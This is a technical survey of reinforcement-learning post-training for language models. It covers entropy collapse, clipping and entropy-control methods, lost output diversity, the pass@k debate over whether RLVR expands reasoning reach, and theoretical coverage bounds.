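Rewarding common tokens and penalizing rare ones lowers entropy, while rewarding rare tokens and penalizing common ones raises it. Hao and colleagues describe entropy collapse as the result of the first two effects consistently outweighing the other two.

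The last row illustrates what *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls the squeeze effect. A penalty on C raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable token gains the most. Here A gains three times as much probability as B, although the penalty gives no information about whether A is better than B.

Experiments link entropy collapse mainly to positive advantages. Jin and colleagues trained one model only on tokens with advantages of zero or above, and its final entropy was 0.015, compared with 0.88 for a model trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or below. Both models had lower average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks (42.3% and 42.7%, respectively) than one trained on all tokens (45.0%). Peng and colleagues found that negative-only training slows the concentration of probability on the top token but does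 not stop it.

Jin and colleagues explain the difference by the fact that common tokens appear most often in the samples, so rewards mostly strengthen them and penalties mostly weaken them. This explanation is incomplete, because rewarding correct answers with 1 and wrong answers with 0 produces the same average gradient as rewarding them with 0 and −1. A constant added to every reward cancels out. In the three-token example where only A is correct, the average update from correct samples alone points in the same direction as the one from wrong samples alone, and both lower entropy. The large difference in practice must come from features that this average leaves out, such as small groups of samples, repeated updates on the same batch, and the rescaling of advantages for each prompt.

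### Clipping, reused samples and training data

Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO often update the policy several times on one batch of samples. They track the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. Clipping removes the token's gradient once a reward has pushed this ratio above 1 + ε_high, or a penalty has pushed it below 1 − ε_low. Both ε values are usually 0.2.

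The upper limit lowers entropy because it mainly restricts rare tokens. If a token starts at a probability of 0.01, rewards can raise it to only about 0.012 before clipping stops the increase. A token that starts at 0.90 would reach the limit only at 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never affects it. The lower limit raises entropy because it stops further penalties on rare tokens. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms both effects by removing one limit at a time.

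DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, therefore raises ε_high to 0.28, a change known as Clip-Higher. In Jin and colleagues' runs, this increased the final entropy from 0.018 to 0.54. Raising ε_low instead of ε_high to 0.28 reduced it slightly, to 0.016. Removing both limits raised it to 0.067, so ordinary symmetric clipping lowered entropy overall.

Petrenko and colleagues show that if every token stays within the limits, one batch cannot reduce entropy below 1 − ε_low times its previous value. This bound offers little protection over a full run. With ε_low = 0.2, 20 successive batches that each reduced entropy by the permitted 20% would leave only about 1% of it.

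More gradient updates per batch usually speed up entropy collapse. With standard clipping, Jin and colleagues measured a final entropy of 0.118 after one update per batch, 0.023 after two and 0.018 after four. With Clip-Higher, where entropy was already rising, extra updates made it rise faster.

Entropy can collapse even with a single update per batch. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares one update per batch with eight. In both cases, entropy dropped sharply from about 0.25 within 50 steps and soon approached zero. The runs with one update used a learning rate 2.8 times as high, which may explain some of the similarity. Petrenko and colleagues found a clearer difference between GRPO with repeated updates, which lost nearly 90% of its entropy, and RLOO with fresh samples for every update,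 which lost considerably less.

Narrower training data also lowered entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiments. They grouped about 17,000 problems by similarity and trained on subsets from the largest groups. Final entropy was lower than with a random subset of the same size in all but one comparison, and it tended to fall as the dataset shrank. The effect on accuracy was small, and 616 similar problems gave results comparable to those from the full set.

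Rounding can also affect entropy. Many training systems store log probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues found that this rounding made tokens reach the upper clipping limit more often and the lower limit less often, and both changes reduce entropy. When they kept the log probabilities at full precision and trained in float16, which has more significant digits than bfloat16, DAPO's entropy rose in one setting instead of collapsing. Some reported cases of collapse may therefore come from the software rather than the algorithm.

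### Remedies that control average entropy

Remedies for falling entropy are designed to preserve average token entropy, the probabilities of particular sampled tokens, or a set of plausible next tokens. The traditional method adds an entropy bonus to the objective, but the bonus's weight is hard to choose. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't improve accuracy over the other runs. Xu and colleagues also used 0.01, and after about 400 steps entropy rose out of control and responses became much longer.

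A KL penalty towards the reference policy stabilised entropy in Cui and colleagues' runs, but accuracy fell.

Newer methods adjust the pressure on entropy during training. Petrenko and colleagues' REPO subtracts β(log π − E[log π]) from each token's advantage. With β = 0.1, this would add 0.136 to the advantage of C in the three-token example and subtract 0.025 from that of A. If entropy falls below its initial level, the algorithm doubles the strength of this correction. If entropy rises too far, it halves the strength and can eventually reverse the correction. Their ADAPO adjusts ε_high in a similar way. Both methods scored higher than the algorithms they modify, GRPO and DAPO. Without such a controller, DAPO's entropy sometimes rose uncontrollably. But the group's best result on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that require several apps, came from RLOO with one update per batch, float16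 and no explicit entropy control.

Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, balances the updates within each batch. It uses Hao and colleagues' approach to estimate how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy. If the updates that lower entropy total 3 units and those that raise it total 1, OPEFO halves the first group and multiplies the second by 1.5, so both total 1.5. Errors in the estimates carry over to the balance. Jin and colleagues instead vary the weight of all positive-advantage tokens, reducing it when entropy is below 0.2 and increasing it otherwise.

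A stable average entropy doesn't show whether the uncertainty is useful. A distribution split evenly between two good next tokens has an entropy of 0.69, but so does one with 90% on one token and the rest spread evenly over 40 useless ones. Yu and colleagues found that token entropy was higher in failed responses than in successful ones for all 12 trained models they compared, so a method that raises average entropy may mainly preserve uncertainty in failed attempts.

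### Remedies that protect particular tokens

Cui and colleagues' two methods act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. For each sampled token, they multiply the deviation of its log probability from the batch average by the deviation of its advantage. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, this product averaged 0.003 across all tokens and 5.65 across the top 0.02%. Most positive and negative products cancel, so the sum for the top 0.02% was more than a third the size of the net total.

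Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a random 0.02% of tokens, drawn from those with a product between 1 and 5. KL-Cov keeps the gradients but penalises changes in the probabilities of the 0.2% of tokens with the highest products, or 0.02% for the larger model. The penalty is relative to the policy that generated the batch, so changes can still accumulate over many batches. After entropy levelled off with GRPO, it stayed more than ten times as high with KL-Cov.

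The table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The groups used different benchmarks and settings, so only numbers in the same column are comparable. The last column gives the final entropy in Jin and colleagues' runs.

| Method | Cui, 7B | Cui, 32B | Xu, 7B | Jin, 7B | Final entropy, Jin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, several updates per batch | 38.6 | 45.8 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 0.018 |
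| GRPO, one update per batch | – | – | 50.1 | 44.1 | 0.118 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 44.0 | 0.539 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 50.7 | 45.0 | 0.209 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 50.5 | 43.5 | 0.197 |
| Fixed entropy bonus | – | – | 47.8 | – | – |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | – | – | – | 45.4 | 0.309 |
| Entropy-guided reweighting | – | – | – | 45.7 | 0.187 |
| OPEFO | – | – | 52.4 | – | – |

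Cui and colleagues found large gains in their 32-billion-parameter runs, but Jin and colleagues did not see such gains in their experiments. Their final entropy varied by a factor of 30, while accuracy varied by only about two percentage points. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, making one update per batch with the higher learning rate improved on ordinary GRPO almost as much as Clip-Cov did, although entropy still collapsed. This suggests that part of the benefit credited to entropy control comes from comparing it with a weak baseline.

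OPEFO scores 2.3 points higher than GRPO with one update per batch. Xu and colleagues also tested versions of OPEFO that adjust only the updates that raise entropy or only those that lower it. They label the baseline for this test as GRPO with one update per batch, but the score they list, 45.5%, is that of ordinary GRPO. GRPO with one update per batch scored 50.1%, and these versions beat it by at most 0.7 points.

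Choosing tokens by covariance may also matter less than Cui and colleagues suggest. Jin and colleagues removed the gradients of the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov, but picked the tokens at random from those with positive advantages. Their average accuracy of 44.9% was almost the same as Clip-Cov's, though entropy ended lower, at 0.058.

Clip-Cov has also produced both stable and failed runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning in practice, describes a run on an agent task in which entropy declined slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64, and accuracy on the simpler questions improved. But when Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Responses ran to the length limit, and almost none gave an answer in the required format. Once nearly every sample failed, few differences in reward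 remained to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely acted on any token.

Peng and colleagues designed CaSP to preserve a set of plausible next tokens. It acts only at positions where the learner is relatively uncertain. After a correct response, it gives part of the sampled token's reinforcement to the N most probable candidates. After a wrong response, it strengthens the penalty only if the sampled token was the most probable one, which avoids adding to the squeeze effect.

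Suppose the learner samples A in a correct response, and CaSP shares 20% of the reinforcement among the top two options (N = 2). The direction of the logit update for A, B and C changes from (0.5, −0.4, −0.1) to (0.4, −0.3, −0.1). A rises less and B falls less, while C falls as before because it is not in the top two.

Peng and colleagues compared CaSP with GRPO, with and without an entropy bonus, on a small artificial problem in which a policy chooses among four options three times and six of the 64 possible sequences earn a reward. Without the bonus, GRPO converged on one successful sequence. With the bonus, GRPO found all six, but only 48% of its samples were correct. CaSP also found all six, and every sample was correct. On mathematics problems, CaSP raised single-attempt accuracy by 17.6 percentage points over the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and increased the share of problems solved within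 256 attempts.

CaSP takes its candidates from the learner's current probabilities, so it does not guarantee a minimum probability for any particular token. A useful but unusual token may never enter the top N, or may drop out after many updates, and then it receives none of the shared reinforcement.

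## How much diversity and reach trained models lose

Researchers have to measure how much variety a finished model has left, because the optimum of an objective and the direction of an update do not determine it. For preference training, they usually sample several responses to a prompt and measure how much the responses differ. For RLVR, they usually count the problems a model can solve within many attempts.

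### Diversity after preference training

In an early measurement, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF reduced variety both among responses to one prompt and between responses to different prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also describes diversity falling as performance on the main metric improves.

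Researchers have since blamed the loss of diversity on DPO in story writing, the reward step in creative tasks, and supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues therefore followed Olmo 3, a family of open seven-billion-parameter models with published checkpoints from every training stage. Its Think and Instruct lineages both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. Think is trained on reasoning written by two teacher models, and Instruct on a broader mix of sources. A third lineage, RL-Zero, applies RLVR directly to the base model.

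For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 responses, represented each response's meaning as a vector, and averaged the distances between the vectors. The table shows this semantic diversity as a percentage of the base model's.

| Lineage | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93 |

In the Think lineage, supervised fine-tuning accounts for the whole net loss of diversity. DPO removed little more, but little was left to remove. In the Instruct lineage, DPO caused the largest fall. Instruct's supervised stage started from the newly fine-tuned Think model, so it raised diversity from 38% to 62%.

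If supervised fine-tuning removes most of the variety, π_ref is already narrow when preference training begins, even though it still has full support.

The trained models lose more diversity in meaning than in wording. In creative writing, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Its stories also beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity but won only about half of these comparisons.

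Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct responses on six tasks with checkable answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following benchmark and 57% to 64% on mathematics, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Concentration can also reinforce a mistake. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than a single greedy answer.

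Karouzos and colleagues attribute the differences between lineages to the training data. This is plausible, but Think and Instruct also had different starting points. The measurements used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 for every model, and top-p removes more responses from a concentrated policy. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from decoding.

### Pass@k and the dispute over RLVR

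The standard measure of reach is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds, averaged over questions. As with practical support, a question with success probability p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k. To estimate it, researchers draw n responses, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The chance that a random selection of k responses includes a correct one is

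1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct responses out of ten, pass@5 is 78%. Simply setting p = 0.2 would give 67%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a model solves one question 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 then rises from 5.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

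*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one run with Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 on 821 held-out mathematics problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems within 1,024 attempts. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

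Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what its RLVR version can do, and state that all of the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution. The first claim has much more evidence than the second, which rests largely on responses to two AIME problems. The second claim is also meaningful only for a stated number of attempts, because a softmax model gives every path positive probability.

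The developers of ProRL, the long training recipe introduced earlier, reached the opposite conclusion. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding: ProRL reaches solutions that sampling from the base model does not, especially on tasks where the base model does badly. Tu and colleagues consider both outcomes possible. They also warn that many comparisons give the trained model more attempts than its base model, which exaggerates any gain.

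### Questions gained and lost

The October 2026 version of *The Invisible Leash?* applies its measure of practical support, described earlier, to eight trained models. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also developed ProRL, compared each trained model with its reference model and sorted the questions into four groups. Preservation means both models solve the question at least once, expansion means only the trained model does, shrinkage means only the reference model does, and "out of support" means neither does. Most comparisons allowed between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per question, but the OLMo comparison allowed 256.

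| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
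| Open Vision Reasoner, 7B | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every model lost more solvable questions than it gained, though most questions remained solvable. ProRL-1.5B-v2 could still solve 93% of the questions that its reference solved, and both 14-billion-parameter models could still solve 99%. Only nine of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained were in mathematics.

The imbalance between questions lost and gained looks larger in counts than in rates. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 6.8% of the 2,563 questions its reference model could solve and gained 5.7% of the 841 the reference model could not. It had about three times as many questions to lose as to gain, although the unsolved ones were presumably harder.

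One of the clearest reversals is on `leg_counting`, a task that requires adding up the legs of the animals in a list. ProRL solves 28% of the questions on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the reference model. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solves only 30%, while the reference model solves 40%. ProRL reaches 30% after two attempts and doesn't improve with more, so for most questions it finds the right answer either almost immediately or practically never.

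On a difficult graph-colouring task, ProRL raises single-attempt accuracy from the reference model's 12% to 96%, but both models reach 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a variant with 20 nodes, the reference model never succeeds on the first attempt and solves 90% of questions within 4,096 attempts, while the ProRL model solves all of them within eight. So whether ProRL has expanded the model's reach here depends on how many attempts one allows.

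The size of this effect at the largest budgets is uncertain. On the 20-node task, the reference's score rises by 4 percentage points between 512 and 1,024 attempts, then by 36 points between 1,024 and 2,048. With a fixed sampler, each extra attempt should add less than the one before, so the second rise should be at most about 8 points, apart from noise. The results at the larger budgets may therefore come from a separate run or different settings. The `leg_counting` comparison stops at 1,024 attempts and does not show this jump.

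Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, the variant of GRPO described in the previous section. Across all six benchmarks except AIME 2024, the supervised model gained 97 questions and lost 46 within 256 attempts, while the DAPO model gained 45 and lost 110. On Minerva, a set of scientific problems, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.1% against 66.9%). Supervised fine-tuning can teach solutions that the model would rarely find on its own, whereas DAPO learns only from the model's own attempts.

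The RLVR objective does not require these losses. With rewards of 0 or 1, the exact optimum keeps the reference model's probability ratios between correct responses, as explained earlier. Wu and colleagues add that the optimum makes no correct response less likely, so it cannot lower pass@k for any k. The losses must come from how training approximates the optimum or from how training affects performance on questions outside the training set. A weak KL penalty may not prevent them. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, adding one with a coefficient of 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128.

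### Solutions that the model no longer starts

A model can still solve a question after losing most of its ways to solve it. Zhou and Li measured this in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) using Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must write an arithmetic expression with a given value. A program can list every solution, so the share a model finds is known exactly.

Training Qwen2.5-3B with PPO raised pass@1 from 5.1% at step 50 to 28.5% at step 275, while the share of solutions found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The later model could still solve 64% of the problems the earlier one solved, but it found only 31% of the earlier model's individual solutions.

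This result depends on the starting point. The untrained model found only 9.7% of solutions, mainly because fewer than 3% of its outputs had a valid format. During training, the model found more solutions at first and then fewer, but the final model still found slightly more than the untrained one.

Most of the narrowing happened at the start of the solution. Between the early and late checkpoints, the average log probability of tokens before the first operation fell by 4.50, compared with 0.28 for later tokens, which gives a density ratio per token of about 1/90 at the start and 3/4 afterwards. The model had kept the ability to carry out rarely used approaches but seldom started them. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operator of such an approach, the model completed it 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without this help.

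### Token entropy and answer entropy

Wu and colleagues tested whether token entropy tracks the variety of final answers, using 32 responses to each question in five mathematics benchmarks.

| Models, before → after RLVR | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B → ProRL | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
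| DeepSeek-7B → AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B → Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |

Answer entropy fell in every case, while token entropy rose in two and fell in two. Skywork ended with lower token entropy than AceReason but slightly higher answer entropy.

Token entropy and answer entropy can diverge because many wordings lead to the same answer. If a model picks between two equally likely synonyms at each step but always gives the answer 42, its token entropy is 0.69 nats and its answer entropy is zero. If another model writes 500 tokens, all deterministic except one that is equally likely to be any of four answers, its token entropy averages only 0.003 nats, but its answer entropy is 1.39 nats.

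Token entropy is therefore a poor proxy for support. A controller that keeps it constant could preserve varied phrasing while the model stops producing some answers. Answer entropy is more relevant, but it counts wrong answers and unfinished responses, so it falls when a model makes fewer mistakes. It is also insensitive to rare answers. If the correct answer has probability 0.001, removing it lowers entropy by less than 0.01 nats, but pass@1,024 for that question falls from 64% to zero.

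### Chance, lucky guesses and small models

A question near the limit of a model's reach can be counted as a loss or a gain by chance. If the base and trained models both solve it once in 8,192 attempts on average, each has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts. About 23% of such questions would then appear as losses and another 23% as gains, even though both models have the same success rate.

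Chance alone would produce gains and losses about equally often, so it cannot explain ProRL-1.5B-v2's 175 losses against 48 gains, but it could explain the differences for Phi-4, OLMo 2 and the vision model. Every model lost more than it gained in the observed counts, but these three cases add little evidence of a real difference.

Lucky guesses are a more serious problem in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 uniform random guesses would include the right one more than 99.9% of the time. With that many attempts, ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 25 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and its reference solved 28. The reference's extra successes may come from more varied guesses rather than better reasoning. The same problem could affect `leg_counting`, whose answers are also single whole numbers.

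Yue and colleagues read solutions to very difficult questions to check whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such questions it solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six questions and the trained model for four of six. The base model's advantage was therefore not just luck, though the AIME sample is very small and the researchers did not check solutions from runs of as many as 8,192 attempts.

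Programming benchmarks provide another check because a guessed program rarely passes every test. On the three in Wu and colleagues' comparison, ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained 16 questions and lost 37. That is a lower ratio of losses to gains than across all the benchmarks, where it gained 36 and lost 163.

Lucky guesses are not evidence of reasoning ability, but if the reward checks only the final answer, they earn full reward, and a coverage coefficient for this reward must include them. Suppose a trained model fails all 8,192 attempts at a question and then becomes the reference for a later stage. By the 95% bound given earlier, any policy that always answers correctly then has a coverage coefficient of at least about 2,700.

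The models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters. The smaller losses at 14 billion suggest that scale may help, but the 14-billion models were also trained differently, and Wu and colleagues tested them with fewer attempts and on fewer tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence about the largest current models, which receive much longer and more varied training.

### Training that extends reach

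A model whose average pass@k falls may still have learned something new, since losses on some questions can hide gains on others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary RLVR spends most of its updates on questions the model can already solve in some attempts. If one of eight attempts at a question succeeds, the estimated success probability is 1/8 and pass@256 is practically 100%. Further updates on that question can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and they continue to concentrate the policy.

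The estimate of 1/8 can be much too high, because a question with a success probability of 0.001 sometimes succeeds by luck, and its pass@256 is only 23%. But the experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the main argument. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, the last 15 epochs raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated only on questions with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

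Making existing skills more reliable can also let a model solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probability of completing a long chain of reasoning is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a problem needs 20 independent steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, a single attempt succeeds about 0.004% of the time and pass@256 is about 1%. At 90% per step, a single attempt succeeds 12% of the time and pass@256 is almost 100%. Training that only sharpens existing skills can therefore expand the set of problems the model solves in practice, so the dispute over whether training sharpens or expands abilities is partly about how those terms are defined.

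GRPO cannot start this process on a question where every attempt fails, because all the rewards are then equal and every advantage is zero. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues get around this by using a teacher model's solutions. In each of three rounds, they use 256 attempts per problem to find the limits of the model's reach, fine-tune it on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems near those limits, and then apply GRPO.

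Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, the new method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed on 538 questions, counted separately for each model. Models trained with the new method solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model, solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 15% of MATH500. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish within the length limit or to use the required format. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR also reached a higher pass@256 than the new method on two of the three benchmarks.

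Two other results suggest that outside solutions can extend a model's reach. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) used teacher guidance on 128 problems that the model could not solve and raised pass@k on AIME at every k up to 256. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on R1's written solutions) had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested. In all three cases, another model supplied responses that the learner would rarely or never have sampled, so the training data no longer depended only on the learner's own support.

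## What happens to online guarantees when the learner's own coverage falls

In most online reinforcement learning, the learner generates the responses it trains on. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, multiplies each sampled response's reward by the gradient of its log probability and averages the products. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a batch contains no correct response, every product is zero and the learner does not change. A learner that solves a question once in 1,000 attempts has a 6% chance of producing a correct response in a batch of 64, and one that solves it once in a million attempts has a 0.006% chance. A frozen reference with full support does not raise these chances, because the training responses no longer come from it.

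### Response coverage and best-of-N

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure how readily a policy π finds optimal responses by its response coverage,

C_π = average over prompts x of 1/π(Y*_x | x),

where Y*_x is the set of responses to x with the highest reward. For a single prompt, C_π is the expected number of samples until the first optimal response, so smaller is better. It also equals the coefficient 1/s derived earlier for a group of equally good responses. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If a model answers 99 prompts optimally half the time and a hundredth prompt once in a million attempts, its response coverage is about 10,000.

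The benchmark is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. The probability that none of the N responses is optimal is at most C_base/N, where C_base is the base model's response coverage. For C_base = 6, this bound falls to 1% at 600 samples. On a single prompt that the base model answers optimally one time in six, 26 samples are enough to bring the probability below 1%.

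Best-of-N always samples from the base model, so its coverage never changes, whereas training changes the model being sampled. Huang and colleagues therefore look for what they call coverage-preserving algorithms, which come within ε of the maximum reward using a number of samples and gradient steps polynomial in C_base, 1/ε and the complexity of the policy class.

### How much the base model decides

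In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count sampled responses separately from reward queries. Let C_cov be the largest density ratio between the KL-regularised optimal policy and the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and R, any algorithm that accesses the model only by sampling needs at least about min(C_cov, exp(R/β)) samples in the worst case, even if it can sample from any policy in the class.

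With d features, an exploratory variant of online DPO, XPO, needs only about d²/ε² rewards, however poor the base model's coverage. But nobody knows how to optimise XPO's objective in polynomial time. Ordinary online DPO needs a reward for every response it samples, so poor coverage increases both the feedback and the computation it requires.

Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, which narrows the search by drawing extra samples from the base model. It needs few rewards, and the number of samples it uses is polynomial in C_cov. They also prove a hardness result for methods that explore only through a modified training objective. Under further assumptions about the model, exploring token by token replaces coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens, which can be exponentially better. None of these bounds applies when a teacher model supplies solutions, as in the last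 experiments of the previous section.

A developer might hope to judge a base model's coverage from its next-token loss. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why this loss is a poor guide. For a data distribution π and a model π̂, they define the coverage profile

Cov_N = probability, over responses y from π, that π(y)/π̂(y) ≥ N.

Best-of-N provably succeeds if and only if the share of good text that the model makes at least N times too rare is small. Next-token loss instead tracks the average logarithm of how many times too rare the model makes good text, which is the forward KL.

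Two models with the same KL can have very different coverage. Suppose one model makes 1% of good responses e^500 times too rare and reproduces the others accurately. A second model makes every good response 148 times too rare. Both have a KL of about 5 nats. With N = 100, the first model misses 1% of good responses and the second misses all of them. With N = 1,000, the first still misses 1% and the second misses none.

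KL gives the bound Cov_N ≤ KL/log(N/e), but this bound is often useless. With a KL of 2 nats, guaranteeing that Cov_N is at most 10% requires N to be 1.3 billion, and with a KL of 50 nats it requires about 10^218. KL over whole responses also tends to grow with their length. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues saw KL improve steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL did.

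Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training can learn good coverage from less data than it needs for a low KL, and without the same dependence on length. For example, if one response has probability 0.001 and is absent from 1,000 training examples, the fitted model may give it zero probability. The forward KL is then infinite, but the model misses only 0.1% of the data distribution.

### When the starting probability is too low

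In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly tested the role of the starting probability. They fine-tuned some models to make a particular film quotation more likely, then rewarded all the models only for writing that quotation.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
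| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 of 10,000 samples | 0 of 10,000 samples |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on the quotation | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned on the quotation | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The two fine-tuned models are the best evidence, because the same networks had failed when they started with a lower probability of producing the quotation. Qwen3-8B, the largest model in the table, failed completely because the quotation was outside its practical support.

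The starting probability alone does not determine the outcome. On one AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.92%, slightly higher than Qwen2-7B on the quotation, but reached only 10.2%. With partial credit for five intermediate results, it reached 92.2%. A learner that never finishes a solution can still sample its first steps, so partial credit provides a signal much earlier, but it also reveals part of the solution. Clay and colleagues could design such a reward because they had a single problem with a known answer. Even with this reward, a model that they had trained to avoid the correct answer failed all 128 attempts, though it earned more partial credit.

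### Coverage collapse with exact gradients

All these failures start from poor coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can also lose good coverage during training. Their construction has one prompt and three kinds of response:

- the best response has reward 1 and base probability 1/6;
- the second-best has reward 1 − 3ε and base probability 1/3;
- about 1/ε poor responses have reward 0 and share the remaining half.

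The base model's response coverage is 6. The learner has a separate logit for each response and follows the exact gradient, so sampling noise and shared parameters play no role. The theorem holds for every ε up to 1/64, every learning rate up to 0.2, and any KL penalty to the base model, including none. Before the learner can stay within ε of the maximum reward, it must pass through a policy whose response coverage is between e^L/7 and 3e^L, where L = 1/(4√ε). The average reward rises throughout this collapse.

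With ε = 0.01 and no penalty, the average reward starts at 0.49. The first gradient step raises the logits of the best and second-best responses in the ratio 0.085 to 0.160, because the second-best is twice as common. Sinha and colleagues found the same drift among equally good outcomes, but here it favours the worse of two. As the second-best response replaces the poor ones, the average reward approaches 0.97. By then the best response is rare, and its small probability also multiplies its gradient, so it recovers extremely slowly.

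Standard convergence proofs for REINFORCE allow for this through an inequality of the form

J* − J(π_t) ≤ c · max_y [π*(y)/π_t(y)] · ‖∇J(π_t)‖,

where J is now the average reward without a penalty, J* is its maximum, and c is a constant. A small gradient shows that the learner is nearly optimal only if the density ratio is moderate. In the offline bounds, the denominator of this ratio was the fixed data policy. Here it is the learner, and the ratio can grow during training.

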